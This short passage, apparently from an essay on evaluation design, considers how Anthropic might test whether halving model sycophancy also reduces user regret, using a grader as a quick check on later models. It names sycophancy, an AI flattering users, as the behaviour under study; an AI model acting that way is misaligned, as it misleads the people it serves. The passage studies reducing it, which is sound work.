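If sycophancy halved and regret fell with it, Anthropic could use its grader as a quick check on later models and repeat the trial occasionally. If regret stayed the same in a trial of that size, the fix would have made the replies more candid without measurably helping users.
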